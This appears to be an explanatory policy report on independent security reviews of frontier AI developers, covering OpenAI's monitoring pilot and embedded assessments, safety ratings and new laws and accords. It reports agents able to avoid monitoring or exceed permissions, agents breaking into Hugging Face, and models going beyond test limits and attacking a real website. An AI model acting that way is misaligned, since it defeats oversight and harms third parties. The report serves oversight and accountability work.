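From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, each had a researcher inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its AI agents. They described the exercise publicly on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A list of outside reviews compiled on 1 October would probably have left this one out, although it had ended seven weeks earlier.

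Even in October, the public saw only part of the result. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

Most outsiders cannot read a developer's SOC 2 report either. Public documents can therefore confirm that a review took place but can almost never rule one out. Developers could fix much of this at little risk by publishing a list of their outside security reviews that gives the assessor, the dates and the systems covered, but not the findings.

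### OpenAI's outside testers

OpenAI has used outside testers for years, mainly to examine its models. It named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and British governments' AI institutes as testers in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a collection of companies' answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The outside testers of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final release candidates.

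In November 2025, OpenAI described open-ended testing in which outside teams reach a conclusion about a "particular frontier capability". For GPT-5, the subjects included long unsupervised tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. The cybersecurity tests assessed the model's skill at attacking, not OpenAI's own defences.

Some of OpenAI's other activities bear more directly on those defences. OpenAI rewards outsiders who report flaws in its systems. It also has voluntary agreements with the two governments' institutes, which its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* presents as help with deploying AI securely. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international questionnaire for AI companies, includes answers that appear to be OpenAI's. According to these answers, red-team assessments "may" follow changes to infrastructure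 or application code. An assessor could not check that statement, because it would be true whether a company tested after every change or after none.

The monitoring pilot by METR and Redwood was more like a security assessment. Software that monitors a developer's agents serves part of the purpose of an insider-threat programme. METR and Redwood had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some of its technical staff. They worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, using OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions.

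METR and Redwood reported faults in OpenAI's system. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the repairs. Their assessment covered the system as it stood up to 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit separately investigated the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They initially had two days on site and later returned twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so its criticism of the company deserves some caution, but the admission about using AI agents comes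 from the researchers' own report.

Six days is short for an investigation on this scale, and well under the 20 that AEF-1 suggests, although the team may have done some of its work away from OpenAI's offices.

In September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for future outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that assessors would examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company manages an activity's risks adequately. They would also check whether staff had followed the conditions in those arguments.

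Another area is safeguards, which OpenAI wants assessors to test with "grey box" access, usually meaning partial knowledge of how a system works inside. It also wants authorised tests of how agents interact with access controls, detection systems and sandboxes (the closed environments in which agents run code). Together, these tests would cover much of what keeps an agent away from the weights, but would leave out much of what keeps people away from them, such as staff vetting and locked server rooms.

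### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work temporarily inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects of assessment as model alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends), safeguards and monitoring systems.

The blogger thezvi quotes the assessors' assignments at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors also published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

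| Assessor | Subject | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
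| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents |

None of these assignments, as described, includes finding out who can copy the weights, how OpenAI vets its staff or whether its training clusters are properly isolated, so the announcements give no reason to expect a finding about the theft of weights. The weights could still be in scope, because the word "safeguards" is broad enough to include access controls, the contracts may go further than the announcements, and OpenAI and METR have yet to agree the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring.

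Some of the findings would still be useful to a security assessor. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's controls, that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so, that no model has tried to during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. The claim about internal use partly concerns insiders. Anyone assessing OpenAI's defences against insiders would need to know if Apollo found an attempt that the company had missed, but the company might be poorly protected against a bribed engineer even if Apollo found none.

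METR may also find security problems by chance, since its staff will sample from checkpoints, each of which is a copy of a model, and might notice one stored in a badly protected place. A security assessor would look for every copy and compare the result with the company's inventory. METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive".

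The Forum's three functions of outside assessment, described earlier, help to distinguish the four assignments. Apollo and METR will mostly use their own methods to look for problems that OpenAI may have missed. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's tests, which is closer to confirmation. Goodfire's work looks more like supplementation because its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Only the work by Apollo, METR and Transluce is likely to produce conclusions that an outsider could use to judge OpenAI.

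OpenAI acknowledges in its post that norms for this work "have yet to be standardized", and the terms of such work vary a good deal. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Transluce controls the text of its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part and decides whether Transluce gets further access. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

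Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. If Transluce found that one of OpenAI's tests missed deception in a released model and much worse deception in an internal one, the public would read only about the released model. A company's most capable model is often unreleased, so this restriction could keep the most serious results from the public.

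Apollo faces a different restriction on interviews, which is that it cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest. If OpenAI applied this rule to a security assessment, the assessor could publish an engineer's remark about a forgotten copy of the weights only after finding the copy or after OpenAI had confirmed it. The rule would protect the company from rumours, but the assessor would have a much greater need for access to the storage systems.

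Critics compared the agreements with a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to thezvi, the three safety researchers OpenAI recently dismissed all see the announcement as a retreat from the promise.

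thezvi welcomes the work and considers the assessors well chosen, but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For security this is the most important criticism. A developer's promise to encrypt weights or restrict access is a claim about its practices, and checking such claims is most of what a security auditor does.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. OpenAI and Transluce plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord on AI, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls.

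### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

Anthropic has promised more outside scrutiny than most developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, credits Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits. But a reader could not learn how well Anthropic protects its model weights from the work by METR and Accenture described in earlier sections.

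Anthropic has also given an outsider employee-level access, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). The access went to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident. It was for safety research, so it does not count as an audit, but it weakens any argument that developers cannot give outsiders such access.

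**Google DeepMind** has a security target that an assessor could partly test, because its Security Level 2+ is based on RAND's lists of measures. The index nevertheless recommends that the company establish independent auditing and appoint an executive responsible for risk. It also found it unclear which internal body could stop a release without executives' agreement, and an assessor who found a serious weakness shortly before a release would need to know whom to tell.

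**Meta** rewards reports of flaws, including catastrophic risks, and the index credits it for this. The index also advises Meta to create a way to audit its framework. The reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person from criticising the company. An assessor should ask whether such agreements affect any interviewees, since a former employee may know about weaknesses that current managers would rather not discuss.

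At **xAI**, the index's reviewers found no procedure connecting the results of dangerous-capability tests to release decisions. A security assessor could have the same difficulty if a framework does not say clearly when a model has crossed a threshold, because it would be unclear when any stronger protections tied to that threshold were required.

The Chinese developers in the index had not published full frontier safety frameworks by June 2026, so an assessor would have to use criteria from elsewhere. The index describes Z.ai as more open than its Chinese peers and credits it with some measures for responding to incidents and limiting threats from models it uses internally. The index gives DeepSeek a failing grade.

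DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had also made the weights of their frontier models public by July 2025, according to the institute. Google and xAI had done so only with less capable models. A security review of a company that publishes its frontier weights would look different, because thieves have no reason to steal a file that anyone can download.

An independent assessor would still have plenty to examine at a company that publishes its model weights. Someone could replace the official file with an altered copy, so digital signatures matter even for public weights. The company also has to protect unfinished models, its training methods and its customers' data. If it decides to keep its next model private, storage and staff access controls that were adequate for a public file might be much too weak.

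### Two ratings based on public documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best scores any company achieved on each criterion. It came to 54 per cent, three times the median. The ceiling is useful for answering companies that call stronger commitments unrealistic, because at least one competitor has already published each commitment it includes.

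Security falls mainly under "risk treatment", where the median was 21 per cent and the ceiling 54 per cent. This part covers containment (controls that stop people from stealing a model and stop the model from copying itself out), safeguards against misuse, and ways of showing that a model is safe. A company's score for risk treatment therefore does not measure security alone, because one company could get the same score for explaining its filters on harmful requests in detail as another gets for explaining how it protects its weights.

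On oversight, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described something like a dedicated risk executive in detail, while Microsoft, G42 and Cohere mentioned a related role without explaining it. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. They warn that this makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

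The AI Safety Index uses 37 indicators in six domains. A panel of seven experts graded each company on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The following table gives the overall grades and the grades in the three domains closest to security.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
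| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The index has no separate domain for a company's own security, so none of these grades measures it directly. Some indicators are related to it, including rewards for finding flaws in systems, internal monitoring, and the reporting of serious incidents. Anthropic's B for governance reflects factors such as company structure and whistleblower protection. It does not rate access control, which matters to anyone choosing where to store confidential documents.

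Both ratings put Anthropic first, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Stelling and colleagues judged frameworks, and the index's panel drew on many of the same public documents. The four indicators in the index's safety frameworks domain also have the same headings as the four parts of the study. The ratings give some confidence that Anthropic has published more detailed commitments than its competitors, but they can't show whether its engineers follow those commitments.

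Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. If one developer published a rule that two people must approve every export of weights but often ignored it, and another enforced the same rule without disclosing it, the first would score higher despite having weaker security.

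The two ratings also differ in how easily others can check them. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their scores, so a second team could score the same documents and see where it disagreed. The index's reviewers also gave written reasons, but the institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all seven reviewers chose C or that some chose A and others F.

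A developer's position in either rating could also change now without any change in how well it protects its weights. The study appeared in December 2025, before Google DeepMind's April framework and Anthropic's July policy. The index's evidence ended before July's break-in at Hugging Face and before AISI and Irregular, a private security testing company, found that models had gone beyond the limits of their tests.

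### Where developers stand on RAND's scale

The Institute for Security and Technology, which is involved in the SL5 project, states that current best practice does not reach SL5. That is about as much as anyone can safely publish, but it gives only an upper limit. A developer below SL5 could be anywhere from SL1 to SL4, which is a very wide range.

Published frameworks give little evidence of a developer's actual security level. Google DeepMind's Level 2+ is a recommended level of protection for certain models, so it shows the company's goal rather than an assessor's finding. An outsider who rates Google DeepMind or Anthropic at "about SL3" based on its policy is estimating how ambitious the policy is.

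Security incidents are not a good guide to a developer's security level either. On the day of the Mythos breach, Anthropic could have had SL3 protection, or much less, on every weight file. To place a developer on the scale, an assessor would have to check RAND's measures at each site that holds the weights and report the weakest result, since a thief needs only one copy.

### What the failures of 2026 had in common

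The Mythos breach depended on a contractor's credentials and on information leaked from a supplier. An audit to certify Anthropic's customer-facing service would probably not have exposed these weaknesses, unless the auditor had examined how contractors reach unreleased models. A red-team exercise like those for banks would have been more likely to expose them, because its intelligence team searches for leaked information and its testers can start with a contractor's login.

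Closing the contractor's account would be only a small part of the fix. An outside assessor would also want to know which other contractors had similar access, whether Anthropic's suppliers still held useful information about its systems, and how long an unfamiliar user could use the model before anyone noticed.

The July failures were different because the models themselves went where they should not have gone. In August, OpenAI (2026) described two cases that happened at its outside testers. In one, AISI had told agents to break into practice networks but to leave several named systems alone. It also gave them live internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, but did not tell them how they were allowed to use it. AISI later counted 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving another developer's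 models.

The evaluation began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers, stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. An assessor should report both the three days between the start of the evaluation and detection, and the hour to containment, because containment was quick but agents working at computer speed can do a lot in three days.

The other case occurred at Irregular. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The fictional target of the exercise happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

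Irregular could have caught this mistake with a simple test before starting, by trying to open an ordinary website from a machine inside the closed environment. If the page loaded, the environment was not closed. Reading the design documents would not have exposed the fault, because they described the environment as isolated.

ITPro reported that misconfigurations at Irregular led to incidents involving Meta and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Developers share testers like Irregular because few firms can do the work, so one mistake can affect several developers. An assessor who accepts a developer's statement that its tester's environment is secure may be relying on the same unchecked assumption as the assessors of all the tester's other clients.

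| Incident | A review that would have looked there | What the follow-up examined |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos | Contractors' accounts, suppliers and leaked information | Access through a vendor's environment, in Anthropic's own investigation |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Attempts to get out of the environments where agents run | The agents' behaviour, with outside researchers on site for six days |
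| Models outside AISI's test limits | The rules and technical limits on agents' internet access | The models' actions, in AISI's own investigation |
| Models outside Irregular's test environment | The tester's network settings | Irregular's own audit, and OpenAI's review of how it handles outside testing |

In three of the four cases, the follow-up described was mainly an investigation by an organisation involved in the incident. This is normal in the first weeks, since those organisations have the logs and need to stop the damage, but it means the public has to rely on their account of how far the damage went. In the fourth case, Hugging Face, outside researchers took part.

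OpenAI promised in August to review its own approach to third-party testing. It listed the right subjects, including how it identifies riskier tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, how testers handle credentials, and when they must stop. It also said it would bring together testers, other developers and government institutes to improve shared practices. Irregular planned to publish advice on containing such tests. If those efforts led to an agreed checklist, two assessors would be much more likely to reach the same verdict on a test environment.

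There may be many more incidents to examine. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. That is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and the 80 incidents could range from trivial to serious. METR had asked to analyse incidents inside OpenAI, according to thezvi, but its first assignment under the November agreements covers only one training run.

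Checking the repairs would take less work than investigating every incident, and outsiders would probably learn more about a developer's current defences. A tester could try to reach the internet from Irregular's rebuilt environment, or use a former contractor's account to look for an unreleased model at Anthropic. METR and Redwood could repeat the attempts that exposed faults in OpenAI's monitoring and find out within days whether the repairs work.

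## What laws and agreements require of security reviews

So far, developers have mostly chosen their own outside reviewers and negotiated the terms with them. Illinois will change part of this in 2028, when it starts requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Other laws and agreements cover model security or the people who assess it. For each, an outsider needs to know whether the developer must secure its models, whether anyone else must check that it does, which criteria the checker uses, and who sees the result.

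### The European Union's security duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act contains the most direct requirement. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025. The Act does not define "adequate" or require an outside security audit.

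A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. A developer that signs it must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. It is less clear whether a signatory could leave out the most sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic did in its ASL-3 standard.

The code also lists protective measures, but a signatory can replace many of them with others that achieve the same objective. Two assessors working from the same list might therefore disagree about whether a substitute was good enough. Signatories report to the Commission's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

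The Commission's power to enforce these duties began in August 2026, and that month it requested information on security practices. The Act allows fines for misleading answers, which makes the answers more reliable than replies to a customer's questionnaire, but they are still the company's own account of its security. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer would therefore not choose its own assessor. But the Act mainly describes access to the model and its source code, and it's not clear that the Commission or its experts could demand to inspect a training cluster.

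### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that the law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers very similar, except for Illinois' audit requirement. All three require developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish transparency reports and send state officials risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

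California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), came first. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company, but the law does not set a level of protection.

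Assessors could read the phrase "unreleased model weights" in two ways. It probably means weights that the developer has not published, including those of models it sells access to, but it could also mean only the weights of models that are not yet on the market. An assessor who took the second view would check Marlow's research cluster and ignore the servers that run its models for customers, although both hold weights worth stealing.

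SB 53 also covers the theft of model weights, but it counts unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt would apparently not have to report it as one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither it nor California's law requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that only the state attorney general can enforce the New York and Illinois laws, so a customer who suspects that a developer has broken its promises cannot sue under them. In California, too, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, but employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

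**Illinois' SB 315** also requires a framework that covers unreleased weights. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that developers must describe how they ensure staff implement the framework. Developers must review it at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine describes detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the report. The law also regulates the auditor's access, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

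Large developers in Illinois must also run an anonymous reporting process for employees and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. An auditor should ask for these summaries, because an engineer may have used the process to report a forgotten copy of the weights.

### Audited against its own promises

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that Illinois' auditors must check compliance with the law's framework requirements. The law firm Akerman, writing before the governor signed the bill, said auditors would determine whether developers "are actually adhering to their stated protocols". An auditor would therefore check that the framework covers the required subjects and that the company follows it. Neither description includes a common level of security that every developer must reach.

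Suppose that in 2028 auditors examine Marlow and a fictional rival, Tern. Marlow promises in its framework that two people will approve every grant of access to the weights and that managers will review all grants each quarter. The auditors find that 9 of 400 grants had only one approval and that managers missed a quarterly review, so Marlow has broken its framework.

Tern promises in its framework to take "appropriate measures to restrict access to unreleased weights". At Tern, 300 employees can read the weights, and one manager approves new access. Tern's auditor finds that the company restricts access and considers the measures appropriate. A reader comparing the two published conclusions would probably think Tern is more secure, but Marlow has much tighter controls.

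Two auditors would probably agree about Marlow, because its promises are definite, but they might disagree about Tern, because each would have to decide what "appropriate" means. The Illinois law will therefore give auditors of the same company the same starting document, but it will not make results from different companies comparable.

Developers could also respond to the audits by making their promises even vaguer. A company that replaced a number with "as appropriate" would be harder to fail. A company could also lower its security target, publish the change with a justification, and be audited against the new text next time. Auditors could discourage this by listing every security commitment the company had weakened or removed since the previous audit.

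Even so, the audits should be useful, because an auditor with access to Marlow's records could find out whether its engineers follow the framework. Common criteria could also develop under the state laws. California requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. If several developers adopted the same finished NIST overlay, for example, auditors could use it to compare them without a new law.

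### California's rules for auditors

California's governor signed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. They regulate AI auditors, and neither sets a security standard for developers.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets them charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, and must consider "lapses in cybersecurity". This is a sensible precaution, because these organisations may hold details of several developers' defences.

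No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, calls the framework voluntary. The bill gives developers some reason to use it, because a court may consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, although the audit does not settle the case.

An earlier version of the law would have gone further towards standardisation. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it would have had a commission publish standards and procedures for AI auditors, at a minimum and a more advanced level. The final law has no such commission. The agency must consider existing standards when it decides which auditors qualify, and convene working groups to help identify other standards.

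AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines this as an audit of internal controls that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an audit of how Marlow protects its unreleased weights would probably count, because California requires Marlow to comply with its framework. An ordinary SOC 2 report for customers probably would not count.

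The legislature also changed the rules on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version would have barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit, and includes a general ban on interests that could impair their independence. An auditor could apparently join the developer soon after the audit ends, so the rule is much weaker than the waiting period Brundage and colleagues recommend.

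Business groups opposed the registry. The Business Software Alliance (2025) wrote to oppose an earlier version of the bill. Citizen Portal, a site that reports on public meetings, quotes Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce calling the bill "premature". She argued that AI auditing lacked objective standards, so a registry would encourage inconsistent work and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared registered auditors to the accountants whose work lets businesses trust one another's finances.

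Bennett was right about the lack of standards, but audits would be inconsistent even without a registry. The registry at least gives people somewhere to report a bad auditor and lets the agency remove one. However, the first audits in Illinois could begin a year before the registry has to open, on the day California's criteria are due.

### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

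Under the White House's four-point AI accord, each company agreed to have controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) concerns what models can do and whether they behave as intended. For example, the companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The quoted passages do not include a promise to protect model weights from theft, so an auditor could follow them closely without examining the weights.

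The outside auditor is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so the audit is another test against the company's own standard. The accord does not create a common auditor or a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to establish standards, and could agree on common security criteria.

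MLex (2026) reported that federal legislation was stalled, although California's governor and major AI companies were calling for national rules in September. An executive order in June asked the government to work with companies to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Asking for cooperation is much weaker than requiring companies to undergo security audits.

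In its defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover theft, tampering, and risks from suppliers and insiders, and the department can then make it a condition of contracts. This could give assessors common criteria, but only for companies that want defence work, and only once contracts include the requirements.

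| Instrument | Must the developer secure its models? | Must an outsider check? | Against which criteria? | Who sees the result? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, to an "adequate" level | No general audit duty; the Commission can investigate | The Act; for signatories, the code and their own security goal | The Commission; at most a summary for the public | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
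| California SB 53 | It must publish its practices for unreleased weights and follow them | No | Its own framework | The public sees the framework; officials receive risk assessments and incident reports | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | No | Its own framework | Much as in California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Yes, every year | The law's framework requirements and its own framework | Law requires publication of audit results | Audits from January 2028 |
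| California SB 813 | No new duty | No | Criteria for choosing auditors, not for developers' security | The state and legislature receive reports on auditors' methods | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No new duty | No, but only registered auditors may do covered audits | Rules on auditors' conduct | The audited company receives the report | From January 2029 |
| White House accord | No promise about weights in the quoted wording | Yes, by voluntary promise | Whether controls work as the company intends | A committee of the company's board | Signed in September 2026 |

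### What RAND found in other industries

Other industries have had compulsory security rules for decades. Mitch and colleagues studied American rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, defence contractors and government cloud services. They count seven regimes, although their overview lists eight because defence contractors face two. They also reviewed published research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

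Mitch and colleagues identified four elements that a working regime needs:

- **Leadership and capacity.** Someone must have the authority, money and expertise to run it.
- **Security requirements.** Companies need to know what they have to achieve or install.
- **Verification.** Someone has to check, through audits, reports, inspections or automated monitoring.
- **Enforcement.** Failure must have a cost, such as a fine, a lost contract or bad publicity.

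If one of these is poorly developed, fewer companies comply. Illinois has its attorney general as an enforcer and will have yearly audits, but it has no common security requirements beyond a list of subjects. By RAND's reasoning, this will probably limit what the audits can achieve.

The study's strongest evidence concerns self-assessment. The US health department at first relied mainly on companies' own assessments of how they protected patients' records. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Department of Defense also let contractors assess their own security. Audits in 2019 found that contractors had not consistently implemented the required controls, and some lacked multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

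Outside checks can fail too. In the payment card industry, some automated scanners missed known flaws, and companies with serious unrepaired weaknesses still received certificates. The health department's investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point numbered 60, while breaches and complaints rose. A government that required audits of AI developers without paying for people to read the reports could easily be short of staff in the same way.

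Mitch and colleagues also compared ways of writing requirements. Prescriptive rules specify how to implement a control, so assessors have less room for judgement, but a rule that suits one site may make no sense at another. A fence is useful around a chemical factory, but a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building would do better to guard that building than to fence its campus. Outcome-based rules avoid this problem but leave assessors more to judge, as FedRAMP's newer route does. Most regimes Mitch and colleagues describe mix the two approaches.

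### Four options for AI

The study sets out four ways to govern the security of AI developers.

Under **government-enforced standards**, Congress would pass a law and a federal regulator would set and enforce security requirements. Developers would register their models, and the computing power used in training would determine how strict the rules were. Developers of the largest models would face regular audits and government penetration tests. Developers would have to report serious incidents, including data theft, within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt, unlike under SB 53. In the study's illustrative scale, fines start at $100,000 for faults such as missing documents and rise to $10 million or more, with daily penalties, for systemic failures.

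**Authorisation for federal use** would extend FedRAMP to cover AI developers. An outside assessor would check the security of any developer that wanted government business, and the developer could lose its authorisation if it stopped meeting the standards. Developers that didn't want federal customers could ignore the scheme.

With **industry-led certification**, developers would form a body that writes requirements, arranges audits and publishes a register of certified companies. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the rules. The study warns that strict rules might discourage companies from joining.

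The fourth option, **self-regulation with government help**, would have no compliance regime. The government would share intelligence about attackers, offer penetration tests, and help with standards and staff vetting, and companies would decide what to adopt.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
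| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are Mitch and colleagues' judgements, because there was too little public data on companies' security to establish which existing regime protects best. They spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers and looked mainly at American rules. The order of the ratings is plausible, but the gap between "medium" and "medium-low" is not a measurement.

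The White House accord falls between the last two options. It includes outside auditors and a promise to develop standards, but no body that could certify or expel a company. The defence framework is closer to the second option, since the government would use its buying power.

### The cost of compulsory reviews

Companies that oppose compulsory security rules object to the cost, the burden on small firms and the loss of speed. The study gives these objections some support. It found that many businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the rules for defence contractors a serious barrier, and that some small firms give up defence work. Small firms often have no security team, and have to pay for upgrades, training and repeated assessments as well as the initial work.

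A regulator can reduce this burden by asking less of companies that pose less risk. The state laws already exempt small companies from their heaviest duties, and in RAND's first option, developers of the least powerful models would only register, meet a basic standard and certify themselves. Frontier developers are also few enough that a regulator could deal with each one individually, which would be impossible for the million or more organisations that handle American health records.

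For large developers, the audit fee is small. The low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an AAL-2 audit is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Preparing for the audit would also take engineers' time, particularly if several governments ask for similar evidence in different forms. Under SB 813, California's agency must accept existing audits where practicable if they meet substantially similar requirements, which should reduce this work.

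The objection about speed applies more to demanding controls than to audits. An auditor can read approval records without delaying a training run, while a rule that stops a developer from connecting its data centres might delay one by years. Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend mainly on how much harm a stolen or compromised model could do. A common requirement would also reduce the competitive pressure to neglect security. Marlow could then hold back a model until its weights were safe without losing customers to Tern, provided Tern had to do the same.
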